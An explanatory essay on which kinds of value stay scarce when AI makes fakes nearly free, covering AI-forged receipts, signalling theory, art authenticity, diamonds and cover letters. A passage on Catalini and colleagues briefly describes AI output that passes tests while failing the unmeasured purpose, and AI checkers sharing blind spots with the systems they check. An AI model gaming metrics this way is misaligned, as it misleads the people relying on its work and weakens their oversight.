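# Which Forms of Value Stay Scarce When AI Makes Fabrication Nearly Free

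## What changes when a convincing fake costs almost nothing

People often buy, lend or pay out on the basis of evidence they cannot check themselves, such as an invoice, a certificate, a photograph of a dented car or a voice on the telephone. Such evidence used to be worth something partly because faking it took skill, equipment or money. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, has removed most of the need for these. Prices that depended on fakes being hard to make are now in doubt, though prices that depended on something else may not be.

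When an employee claims back the price of a business dinner, the employer, who was not there, relies on the receipt. A receipt never proved that the dinner took place, but it was decent evidence because, for most employees, forging one was more trouble than the dinner was worth. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) recalls in *Faking Receipts with AI* that a fake once required special paper and printers and later, when receipts became computerized, some artistic skill. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, writes that just before AI, people relied on templates from "sketchy web sites". A free image generator can now make a fake receipt in under a minute, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026).

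AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims, found no AI-made receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. By that September the share was about 14%, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025), and by mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%. The May figure is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, who claimed a total of $148,143, or about $100 a receipt. These shares are good evidence that AI has replaced templates as the forger's tool, but they cover only the fakes AppZen caught, so they don't show how many got through or whether fraud as a whole has grown.

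In a June 2026 survey by Emburse, another expense-software firm, which PYMNTS also reports, four in ten US employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt: 19% invented a purchase, 15% inflated a real one and 6% recreated a receipt they had lost. This is hard to reconcile with the remark of AppZen's co-founder, in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, that fakes are still "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts. Most of those employees may have done it only once, or the software may miss many fakes. Both firms sell products meant to address the problem, so neither number deserves much weight on its own, but nobody disputes that fake receipts have become cheap to make.

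### Why people believe a claim

Two costs help show which claims still hold when convincing fakes cost almost nothing. *Fabrication cost* is the cost of making a fake that passes the usual checks. *Verification cost* is the cost of finding out whether a good, a document or a person is what it is claimed to be.

The fabrication cost depends on what the usual checks are. If the finance department starts comparing receipts with the company's card payments, a fake receipt needs a matching payment, so the fabrication cost goes up even though the picture is just as cheap to make.

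A claim can stay credible because it is expensive to fake, because it is inexpensive to check, or because somebody pays if it turns out to be false. Receipts are no longer expensive to fake, so PYMNTS argues for inexpensive checks against card records, merchant codes and payment times, which can confirm that a purchase happened regardless of how realistic the receipt looks. Where no inexpensive check exists, a buyer can look for a guarantor, a person or firm that pays if its statement of authenticity proves false. A solvent firm's guarantee is as good as it was before AI, but buyers now have more reason to check that the firm issued it.

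Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens to a market that has none of these, using second-hand cars as the example. Owners learn over time whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on offer gets worse, buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars drop out too. This is the *lemons problem*. In Akerlof's model, no cars are sold even though buyers value any given car 50% more than its owner does.

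How much doubt lowers a price depends on how common fakes are and what a fake is worth to the buyer stuck with it. But whatever the numbers, the harm from dishonesty includes, as Akerlof pointed out, both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never takes place because buyers have become wary. Cheap fabrication makes this worse because more people can afford to pass off bad goods as good ones.

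Sellers of good things can distinguish themselves by doing something that sellers of bad things would find too expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyses this for job applicants. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education. If education costs able people less, counting time and effort as well as money, there can be a level of education that only they find worth acquiring, and the employer can infer ability from it. Economists call such an act a *costly signal*. The signal works only if it costs more for those who lack the quality. If the cost is the same for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

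Spence distinguished signals, which an applicant can alter, from indices, which are visible traits the applicant cannot alter, such as age. AI has turned some indices into signals when people meet on a screen or over the phone. A stranger's face and voice used to be almost impossible to alter there, and people treated them as fixed.

### What AI can fake cheaply, and what it cannot

As of December 2026, AI produces convincing text, images, voices, video and records of nearly every kind at almost no cost. UNU's *Why Administrative Procedures Are Your New Attack Surface* lists hotel invoices, diplomas, business licences and photographs of damage for insurance claims as examples. The fraud chief of the credit bureau Experian calls AI-made documents in mortgage lending "near impossible" to detect (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*).

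AI does not mine and refine gold or age an oak panel by three hundred years. But few people who own gold have ever tested it. They hold a bar with a certificate, or a claim on a bar in a vault, and AI can fake the certificate. Scarcity therefore protects a buyer only if someone the buyer trusts has examined the metal.

AI also cannot fake a person's physical presence, although a video call does not count as presence. Nobody can change whether a past dinner took place, but anyone can now fake a record of one. Real events leave traces in several places at once, which helps with verification. UNU argues that faking one document is trivial, but that faking a consistent story across digitally signed files, booking records, card transactions and receipts from the destination is far harder.

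Agreement between records is evidence only when some of them come from a party that the claimant does not control, such as a bank or an airline. In August 2026 Microsoft's researchers found a campaign of more than a million scam emails, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*. A fake chief executive forwarded a made-up correspondence with a real software supplier, including invoices, and told the accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. Microsoft saw signs of AI assistance. The invoices, the correspondence and the executive's instructions all supported one another, but their agreement was not evidence because the same people had written all of them.

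### The argument that checking will fall behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the trouble reaches well beyond forgery, to any work that people hand over to AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating the task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people, and they write it like this:

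verification cost = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is right. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program compiling, and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because whoever vouches for the result is responsible for it until then. Experienced checkers can shorten the wait by spotting problems early, but they charge more. If pay rises faster than experience, the best checking becomes more expensive as checkers improve.

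A firm automates a task when AI does it for less than the human wage. It verifies the result when checking costs less than the maximum it is willing to spend. These two thresholds divide all work into four regimes.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **AI is dearer than a person** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

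On this account, early AI products such as chatbots and image generators did well because users could judge the output in seconds. Firms still use AI in the worrying "runaway risk zone", where output is hard to check, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the eventual damage.

Catalini and colleagues call the output of that zone *counterfeit utility*. It passes the automated tests and meets its targets but fails to serve the purpose that nobody measured. Their examples are working code with a hidden security flaw, a teaching program that raises satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers, and a fund whose steady returns conceal a risk that has not yet caused losses. None of these requires a forger, but the buyer is in much the same position as someone with a forged certificate, because the product passes the usual checks and the loss comes later.

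Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between doing work and checking it to widen, only partly because computing is cheap. People learn to check work by first doing it as juniors, and AI is taking the junior work. Senior people produce training data for the next AI system every time they correct the current one. If this is right, value moves towards whatever makes output trustworthy. Catalini and colleagues predict a premium for goods with verifiable *provenance*, the record of where a thing came from and who has owned or handled it. They also predict that AI firms will compete more on their ability to pay when the work goes wrong than on the work itself.

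The paper presents a model but does not test it against data. It cites other people's findings, such as a 16% relative fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it does not estimate its own two cost curves and only sketches the parts about provenance and liability. Much of the conclusion follows from assuming that computing power grows freely while checking depends on human hours. A press summary, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), says the time a human needs to check the work is "fixed by biology", which may be true, but humans don't have to do all the checking.

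### When AI does the checking

SAP Concur, an expense platform, already runs more than 80 million compliance checks a month with AI, according to PYMNTS. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both these checks and fakes.

Catalini and colleagues anticipate this objection and include AI checking in their model. They argue that it creates false confidence. An AI checker that learned from much the same material as the AI worker will tend to miss the same mistakes, so more of the output looks verified while less of it is sound. They represent this effect as a penalty that multiplies the rate at which AI systems drift away from what people wanted, and they assume that the penalty is far greater than one. They do not measure it, which is a serious gap because the dispute over whether AI can check AI depends largely on its size.

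The effect is probably large in some cases and negligible in others. Software that inspects images of receipts competes with software that generates them, which Schneier reasonably calls an "arms race". PYMNTS claims that an AI-made receipt leaves nothing to detect in the image. If that is true, AppZen's software must have used something besides the image to flag 1,471 of them. For a program that looks up the card payment, the quality of the image doesn't matter, and neither do any blind spots it shares with the image generator about what a real receipt looks like.

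The clearest example of easy checking is a computer-checked proof. A person or an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Finding the proof may take years or an enormous amount of computing, but checking it usually takes very little of either. The author's honesty and reputation don't matter. Barring a bug in the checker, a fake can't pass, because anything that passes is a valid proof of the formal statement. A person still has to read that statement and make sure it expresses the intended theorem, but this is normally much less work than reading the proof.

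Catalini and colleagues accept this. They list proofs and AI predictions of how proteins fold under "easy verification", where checking an answer takes far less work than understanding how the machine found it. So the disagreement is about how much of the economy's work is as easy to check as a proof, and how much is as hard to check as a venture capital fund's investments.

The image of a receipt in an expense claim cannot settle whether a dinner took place, unlike a proof, whose file contains everything that makes it valid. The bank's record of the payment comes close to settling the question, and an employer with access to that record can check it for almost nothing.

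## Working out what a buyer is paying for

An employer wants a receipt only as evidence that a payment took place. Most goods, though, sell for several reasons, and cheap copies weaken only some of them. To judge whether AI will lower a good's price, it helps to start by separating the things the buyer is paying for.

A buyer is usually paying for one or more of five things. *Use* is what the item does for its owner, the way a coat keeps out the cold. A *link* connects the item to a particular maker or event, as with a canvas Vermeer painted or the ball from a cup final. *Exclusivity* means other people cannot have the item, and the extra buyers pay for this is the *exclusivity premium*. *Human involvement* means a person, no matter who, did the work or is in the room. A *legal right* entitles the owner to something, such as a seat, a rent or permission to print a picture.

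Now imagine a physically perfect copy, sold openly as a copy, and ask of each part whether the copy would supply it.

| Part of the price | Would a perfect copy supply it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | A copied chair is just as comfortable |
| Link to a maker or event | No | A copy of Lincoln's hat never sat on Lincoln's head |
| Exclusivity | No, and it may reduce the original's | A second print of a "unique" picture |
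| Human involvement | Only if a person makes the copy | A painting that a student copies by hand |
| Legal right | No | A photocopied deed conveys no land |

The price of such a copy roughly measures what the use is worth, because nobody who wants only the use needs to pay more. Whatever the original costs above that must be for the other parts. *Artificial Authenticity* (Adler, 2023), a law article on the art market, gives an example. In 2011 the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to show a neon sculpture by Glenn Ligon that spells out "America". The Tate in London owned it and had it set up for British voltage. Ligon pointed out that the firm that had made it was in Brooklyn and could make another, so the Whitney showed a copy and presumably destroyed it afterwards. Adler writes that anyone could order the same copy and that it would be worth what a neon sign is worth. By comparison, a painting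 by Ligon has sold for $3,973,000.

This subtraction describes today's prices, but it is a poor forecast of prices once copies become common, because copies can lower or raise what people will pay for the original.

### Why an original is worth more than its duplicate

*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) tested two explanations for why people value an original artwork more than a copy. One is that they value the original as a creative performance, which a copyist does not repeat. The other, which psychologists call contagion, is that they feel the artist's touch has left something behind in the object, as fans feel about a rock star's old jacket.

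*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of the five experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the scene independently, and they gave the paintings similar values. The other half read that one artist had copied the other, and they valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Both groups were told that only one of each painting existed, so they differed only in the story they read about how the paintings were made.

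In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more when the sculptor had worked on it by hand than when machinery had done the work, and the effect was larger if the sculptor made only one. Handwork made far less difference to how they valued the furniture. *Mind in the Object*, which reports six experiments of its own, suggests this is because people prize handmade things when they see them as the maker's personal expression, which is easier with jewellery than with a table.

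Participants in Newman and Bloom's experiments didn't pay for anything, and those asked to "value" a painting may also have been guessing what it would sell for rather than what they would pay themselves. The taste for originals also varies. *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, a study of 609 people, found that the gap between originals and copies differed between American and Indian respondents, both for a painting and for a celebrity's sweater. In a small study of 37 undergraduates, described in Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People*, people more readily accepted a duplicate tool than a duplicate artwork as a continuation of a destroyed original, as the split predicts, since a tool's value lies almost entirely in its use.

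Adler argues that copyright hardly matters in visual art, since artists earn most of their money from originals and copies are worth almost nothing. Cheap copies therefore don't undercut artists in the way copyright theory assumes. Prices depend on a *norm of authenticity*, under which a work is worth a lot only if the art world accepts it as the artist's own.

The norm can attach to a certificate instead of the artwork it comes with. Dan Flavin made sculptures from ordinary fluorescent tubes, which anyone can buy, so the tubes count as a Flavin only with their certificate. The lawyer Stephen Susman bought one in 1992 and later lost the certificate. In 2006 Christie's refused to sell the work and told him it was worthless, although the tubes were intact. Adler prints a copy of the lost certificate, but Christie's requires the original. The owner can replace the tubes but not the certificate,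 which works much like a legal right.

Authenticity also comes in degrees. A print of Diane Arbus's photograph of a boy with a toy hand grenade, made during her lifetime, sold for $785,000 in 2015. The highest price for a print of the same image made by her authorised printer after her death is $229,000, paid in 2007. Some of the gap may be due to a rise in the market between the two sales. Adler cites a more typical discount of 30% for posthumous editions.

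The painter Wade Guyton prints large canvases on inkjet printers. In 2014 Christie's estimated that one would sell for $2.5–3.5 million, and Guyton, reportedly disgusted, tried to spoil the sale. He printed more copies from the original file and posted photographs of them spread across his studio floor. The canvas sold for $3.525 million. Adler takes this as a sign that copies can raise the price of an original. That reads a little too much into the price, because auction prices normally include the buyer's fee and estimates do not, so the winning bid was probably about $3 million, within the estimate. The copies didn't visibly lower the price, though Guyton's printers make errors, so no two canvases are exactly alike.

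Adler concludes that authenticity in art is a "mutually agreed upon fiction". This seems right for Flavin's fluorescent tubes but too strong for Old Masters, since whether Vermeer painted a canvas is a matter of fact. But a convention can sustain a price for a very long time. The owner of a Flavin depends on the estate and the auction houses continuing to honour certificates, and cheap copies of the tubes don't threaten that.

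### What people pay for others to go without

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, measured the exclusivity premium directly. They propose that people enjoy owning what others want and cannot get, and they write a buyer's valuation roughly like this:

valuation = own taste + α × (the keenest excluded person's taste − own taste)

The second term adds to the buyer's valuation only when someone excluded from having the thing wants it more than the buyer does. α measures how much the buyer cares about that difference. If a shirt is worth $4 to the buyer and $7 to someone who cannot have it, an α of 0.5 raises the buyer's valuation to $5.50.

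In their first experiment, 118 people in a university laboratory could buy a custom T-shirt. Each wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had written a higher figure bought a shirt at that price, so nobody gained by understating their maximum. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying. There were enough shirts for everyone, and barring people at random gave no information about the shirts' quality. Yet the median maximum among the remaining people was $5, compared with $2.50 when nobody was barred.

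The effect is smaller on other measures. Average willingness to pay in the same experiment rose by nearly 50%. In a later online experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for an art print if everybody could buy one and if a random 40% of people could not. The median price was $4 in the first scenario and $6 in the second. *What will be scarce?*, Imas's essay on the economics of advanced AI, describes this as nearly doubling, but it is a 50% increase. Even so, a seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to supply would have made more profit by turning away 40% of the customers.

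In a further experiment with 446 people, the premium depended on how much others wanted the print. When buyers knew that the others in their group wanted it at least as much as they did, raising the number who might be shut out from one to three added 68 cents to an average bid of $3.67. When they knew that the others wanted it less, exclusion added nothing. Even among the better-informed buyers with keen rivals, 51% bid more as exclusion rose and 20% bid less. These are small sums for small objects, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to bids on a million-dollar painting. But even for expensive works, being the only owner probably adds little value unless others are disappointed to miss out.

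Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI changes the premium. People bid for physical art prints described as human-made or AI-made, and as one of a kind or one of many. Being one of a kind added 44% to the value of the human-made prints but only 21% to the AI-made ones. Imas thinks this is because people see anything AI makes as reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

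The essay gives no sample size or margin of error, and Imas has described the result in two ways. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that the comparison was between one print and 500, and that for AI prints there was "no difference". Perhaps the 21% was too uncertain to tell apart from zero, or Imas was rounding in conversation. Either way, exclusivity added more to human work, but the size of the gap is still too uncertain to use in setting prices.

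Guyton's canvas makes the explanation look incomplete. He was openly reproducing it on Instagram, and a buyer still paid millions for it. The buyer presumably wanted the canvas that Guyton had made in 2005 and sold as a single work, and no later printing could be that canvas. Nobody cares about the first copy of an AI image in this way unless somebody famous made it.

### Lab-grown diamonds

A lab-grown diamond is chemically and visually identical to a mined one and takes only weeks to grow. AI has little to do with this, but lab-grown diamonds show what happens when a physical product that people bought partly for its rarity becomes cheap to make.

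The price of lab-grown diamonds has fallen 96% since 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*, which reports an investigation by the review site Wirecutter. It was still falling in July 2026, though more slowly, according to JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Prices Show Signs of Stabilizing*. Natural diamonds have fallen less, but still sharply. One-carat stones have lost more than half their price since the start of 2022, according to *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026). Randall (2026), in *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms*, puts the fall in natural prices at 51% from their post-pandemic peak.

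Uncut diamond prices fell further in 2026. The average price that the mining company De Beers received dropped 32% in the first half of the year, to $105 a carat, while its price index dropped 16%, according to IDEX's *Are Diamond Prices Really Rising?*. The index is the better measure of price changes because the average also falls when a company sells a cheaper mix of stones.

A buyer who only wants the sparkle can now get it from a lab-grown diamond for about a twenty-fifth of what one cost in 2020. Nearly all of what people still pay for a natural diamond must therefore be for its origin and rarity. If they had always paid only for those, and still valued them as much, cheap copies would not have lowered the price of natural diamonds. So either much of the old price was for the sparkle, or the premium for origin and rarity has shrunk too.

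A large diamond used to show that its owner had money, but there are signs that it now does so less reliably. *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* describes ring owners asking on social media, "Does this look too big?" Imas and Madarász, who use diamonds to illustrate their theory, argue that a cubic zirconia fake may impress onlookers just as well as a real diamond, but its owner gets no extra pleasure from it because nobody longs for a fake. A lab-grown diamond, by contrast, satisfies many of the people who would otherwise have gone without, which on their theory should make a natural stone less enjoyable to own.

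Other explanations account for some of the fall. Measuring from a post-pandemic peak makes any decline look larger, and Chinese demand has been weak. Mine closures are ambiguous evidence. *Same sparkle, different story* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Rio Tinto ended production at its Diavik mine in Canada in March 2026. De Beers suspended its biggest South African mine in July, citing a need to cut costs. Al Cook, who runs De Beers, says that mines are closing because they are old, supply is falling by more than 10%, and prices have begun to rise. He has a commercial interest in saying so, though his point about supply is plausible.

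Diamond World's *Diamond Market Splits as Mid-Tier Natural Stones Face Pressure* (2026) reports that small, ordinary natural stones, which compete most directly with lab-grown ones, have come under pressure, while larger and finer stones look more resilient. This split is the best evidence that lab-grown stones matter, because a general slump in demand would not obviously spare the best stones unless the richest buyers happened to be doing well. Lab-grown competition is probably the main reason for the split, but it may not explain the whole 51%.

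In 2025 the Gemological Institute of America, the best-known grading laboratory, stopped giving lab-grown diamonds the detailed colour and clarity grades it gives natural ones, and now sorts them into "premium" and "standard". Those grades largely measured rarity, and near-flawless stones are not rare when a factory can grow them to order. For the buyer of a natural diamond, the most valuable information in the grading report may now be that the stone is natural.

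### Will spending move to human work?

Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement. He calls this part of the economy the *relational sector*, and includes nurses, teachers, therapists, waiters and tailors as well as artists. His opening example is coffee, which machines can make. Starbucks tried running its shops with more automation and fewer people, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

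As AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, the same wage buys more, so people are in effect richer. Richer people spend a larger share of their income on things with a high *income elasticity*, meaning that demand for them grows faster than income. Demand for food grows more slowly because people can eat only so much, which is why the share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that this income effect explains over 75% of past shifts between sectors, while changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter.

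Imas argues that relational goods have an especially high income elasticity because part of their appeal is exclusivity, and the desire for what others lack is hard to satisfy. American spending data fit this loosely. The richest fifth of households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. But restaurant bills also cover food and rent, and people may pay school fees to improve their career prospects, so spending in these categories is a crude measure of what people pay for human contact.

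Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, doubts that comparing rich and poor people helps much in predicting the future. In a reply to the essay, he notes that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that societies have become hundreds of times richer since then. Yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still about zero, presumably because people keep inventing other things to buy. In the interview with Patel, he imagines a Mongolian economist in the distant past who knows that automation is coming. The economist might predict that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horse-like transport they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers.

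Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector includes any job where customers would pay more to keep a human doing one step, such as a doctor who delivers the diagnosis in person. But he accepts the core of the objection. He told Patel that if machines produce new kinds of goods fast enough, labour's share of income goes to zero even if people have all the human services they want. Trammell thinks either outcome is possible. Nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human in most jobs, so neither has the data to settle the question.

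Trammell seems to have the stronger argument about shares. But buyers and investors care about prices, and singers can take a negligible share of a vast economy while still charging far more than they did in a poor one. They would suffer if customers didn't mind whether the singer was human.

### Paying for human work that nobody can recognise

Imas himself uses the horse as a test case. People wanted transport and didn't care whether a horse supplied it, so cars replaced horses. Human work will avoid the same replacement only if people value the human as well as the result. The cleanest way to check this is to give people human and machine results that they cannot tell apart.

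Research summarised by Columbia Business School used 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. People generally could not tell which was which, even when they felt sure they could. The resulting paper, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, finds that people valued work more when it was labelled as human-made, and marked it down even when AI had only helped. The preference for human work is real, but it depends on the label, so someone who falsely labels an AI image as human-made can collect the premium.

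People can rate a work lower without being willing to pay less for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people assess a short story. Those who believed that AI had written it rated it lower, but they were willing to give up about as much money and time to read the ending as the others. The print buyers in Imas and Mandel's experiment, however, paid more for human work. This may be because a print hangs on the wall as one person's work, while a reader in the middle of a story mostly wants to know what happens, but two experiments are limited evidence.

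Labelling AI work has not protected human sellers where buyers want only to use what they buy. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after it began accepting AI images, which it labelled. In almost every category, AI sellers entered and other sellers left. Any given image became less likely to sell, and AI images almost completely took over some niche categories. A firm that needs a picture for a brochure is paying for the picture's use and a licence to print it. An AI image can serve that use, and the platform supplies the licence.

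Physical presence is harder to replace. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) report in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* that a record 159 million people went to shows by the concert company Live Nation in 2025. They connect this with AI making other entertainment cheap, but concert attendance can rise for many reasons. The figure shows only that cheap AI content has not stopped people from going to concerts.

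Joralemon (2026), in *The OnlyFans Economy*, examines a case where content is delivered on a screen and close substitutes are nearly free. OnlyFans is a subscription site, best known for pornography, whose performers are real people with verified identities. AI can make unlimited pornography to order, yet the site took in $7.22 billion in 2024 and paid over $5.8 billion of that to performers. Joralemon argues that subscribers pay for provenance, the knowledge that they are dealing with a particular person.

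According to Joralemon, the site protects that value in three ways. It verifies identity, which attracts subscribers. It uses encryption and barriers to automated copying to keep the material on the site. It also uses copyright to remove leaked copies, since a leaked video of a real performer is also authentic and would compete with the paid one. Copyright, which Adler finds nearly irrelevant to painting, matters here because a copy of a video gives viewers most of what the original does. The arrangement suits performers who are already famous and platforms that can afford lawyers. Joralemon worries that newcomers will have to pay private firms to prove who they are, and proposes the Library of Congress as a public "digital notary".

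The sales figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. They are from 2024, when AI video was much worse than it is now, and some subscribers may have preferred real performers because the product was better. Joralemon cites a forecast of $2.5 billion for the synthetic market in 2025, growing 27% a year, so many customers evidently don't need a real person. Even when a performer's face is verified, a subscriber paying for that performer's attention may be getting a stranger's or a machine's, because some performers hire agencies to write their private messages.

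## Checking whether a costly signal still carries information

A personal message once showed that somebody had spent time on it. OnlyFans subscribers hope they are paying partly for that time, and employers used to read job applications as a sign of effort too. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter*, when an excellent letter took hours, only strong candidates who really wanted the job would write one. The letter was therefore evidence of ability and interest, almost regardless of what it said, but now anyone can produce one in minutes.

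Job applications are worth studying even for readers who never hire anyone, because researchers have measured few other signals so well. An online job market recorded the letters, the time people spent on them and how the work turned out, both before and after AI arrived.

### How far the cost can fall

In a version of Spence's model with two kinds of worker, half of all applicants are good workers, worth 100 to an employer, and half are weak workers, worth 60. Employers compete for staff, so they pay whatever they believe a worker is worth. Writing a tailored letter costs a good worker 10 in time and effort and a weak worker 50.

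If employers believe that only good workers write letters, a letter raises the wage from 60 to 100. That gain of 40 exceeds the letter's cost to good workers, which is 10, but not its cost to weak workers, which is 50. Only good workers therefore write letters, so the employers' belief is correct and the signal is *separating*. Good workers are left with 90 after paying for the letter, and weak workers, who don't write one, get 60.

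If AI cuts both costs to 1, weak workers start writing letters too. Employers then get a letter from everyone, so they learn nothing from it and pay the average, 80. The signal is now *pooling*. Everyone still spends 1 on the letter, because an employer might take its absence as a sign of weakness and pay only 60.

Letters can cost less to write and still carry information. If AI cut the cost to 2 for a good worker and 41 for a weak one, letters would separate the two as well as before, since a weak worker would still lose by writing one. The signal survives as long as the weak worker's cost stays above 40, the gain from being thought good.

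If a letter costs weak workers slightly less than 40, the signal weakens but does not disappear. At a cost of 30, some weak workers write letters, and each one who does lowers the wage for workers with letters. Once a third of the weak workers are writing, that wage has fallen to 90. A letter then raises a weak worker's wage by exactly what it costs, so the rest have no reason to write one. The table assumes that a letter never costs a good worker more than 10.

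| Weak worker's cost | Who writes a letter | Wage with a letter | Wage without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 | Good workers only | 100 | 60 |
| 30 | Good workers and a third of weak ones | 90 | 60 |
| Below 20 | Everyone | 80 | 60, if anyone tried it |

The gain from faking a signal matters as much as the cost. If weak workers were worth only 40, being taken for good ones would gain them 60, and a letter that cost them 50 would no longer deter them. A signal that is reliable when little is at stake can therefore fail when more is at stake, even if faking it is no easier.

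### Freelancer.com before and after AI

Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post one-off tasks and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own AI tool, which writes a proposal at a click.

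To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Answers about the particular job counted double, but a proposal got no credit for them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

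Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers paid for the job-specific part of the score, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they paid for the general part, which reflected text a worker could paste into every application.

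Tailoring was apparently valuable because it took effort. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. When the same worker spent longer, the proposal was more tailored, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even a minute of writing can help distinguish between workers, because those who apply for dozens of jobs and win very few have little to gain from any one proposal, so a small effort can be enough to put them off.

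After AI arrived, the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's tailoring score fell from $26 to about $15 for jobs posted from late March 2024. Average scores rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and proposals from the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9. Among those AI-written proposals, the ones workers spent more time on tended to score lower. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would finish with five stars. That result comes from only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers cannot see how much time a worker spent.

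Proposal scores became more spread out once AI was available, presumably because some workers used it and others did not. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer infer much about the worker from the difference. They still paid $15 for tailoring, which is a little puzzling. They may have been slow to notice the change, or they may like reading a proposal that addresses their problem. The data stop in mid-2024 and AI has improved a great deal since, so the figure may well be lower today.

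### Simulating a market without the signal

AI changed not only the proposals but also how fast people code and which tasks employers post, so comparing hiring before and after 2022 would mix several effects. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before AI.

In the model, each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort is easier for abler workers, and employers see the proposal but not the effort. Galdin and Silbert estimated how each choice affected the chance of winning the job, then inferred the ability and costs that would explain the choices workers made. They found that employers valued one standard deviation of ability at about $52. The other things employers could see, such as a worker's reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

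Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with signalling removed. Workers competed on price, and employers had to guess ability from reputation and other visible traits. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than in the market before AI, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed such a shift on the real site, where proposals kept some of their value.

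The shift happened partly because more capable workers tended to need higher pay, perhaps because they had better uses for their time. Price competition therefore favoured weaker workers. Capable workers who needed high pay did worst, and employers hired them 24% less often.

In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, average wages fell by 5% and workers' total benefit from the market fell by 4%. Employers gained very slightly, since lower wages made up for weaker hires. The combined benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%. The paper calls the result an "alarmingly dystopian race-to-the-bottom", but these losses are modest.

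A more serious reservation is that Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from prices and from the time people put into proposals, without looking at anyone's code. The link between time spent and five-star ratings supports the inference, but the most diligent applicant is not always the best programmer. The direction of the shift is believable, but the exact percentages depend heavily on the model.

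### Do other studies agree?

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site, so their paper is more a check on the method than a second case. They looked at 5 million cover letters for programming and marketing jobs and measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between each letter and the job post. After the site launched its AI tool, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 51%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers by 79%.

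Workers had used the tool for only 17% of the letters. Employers could not tell which ones, so they had reason to discount all tailored letters, including those people had laboured over. Some of the other 83% were probably AI-written too, because GPT-4, a much better general-purpose model than its predecessor, had come out a month before the tool.

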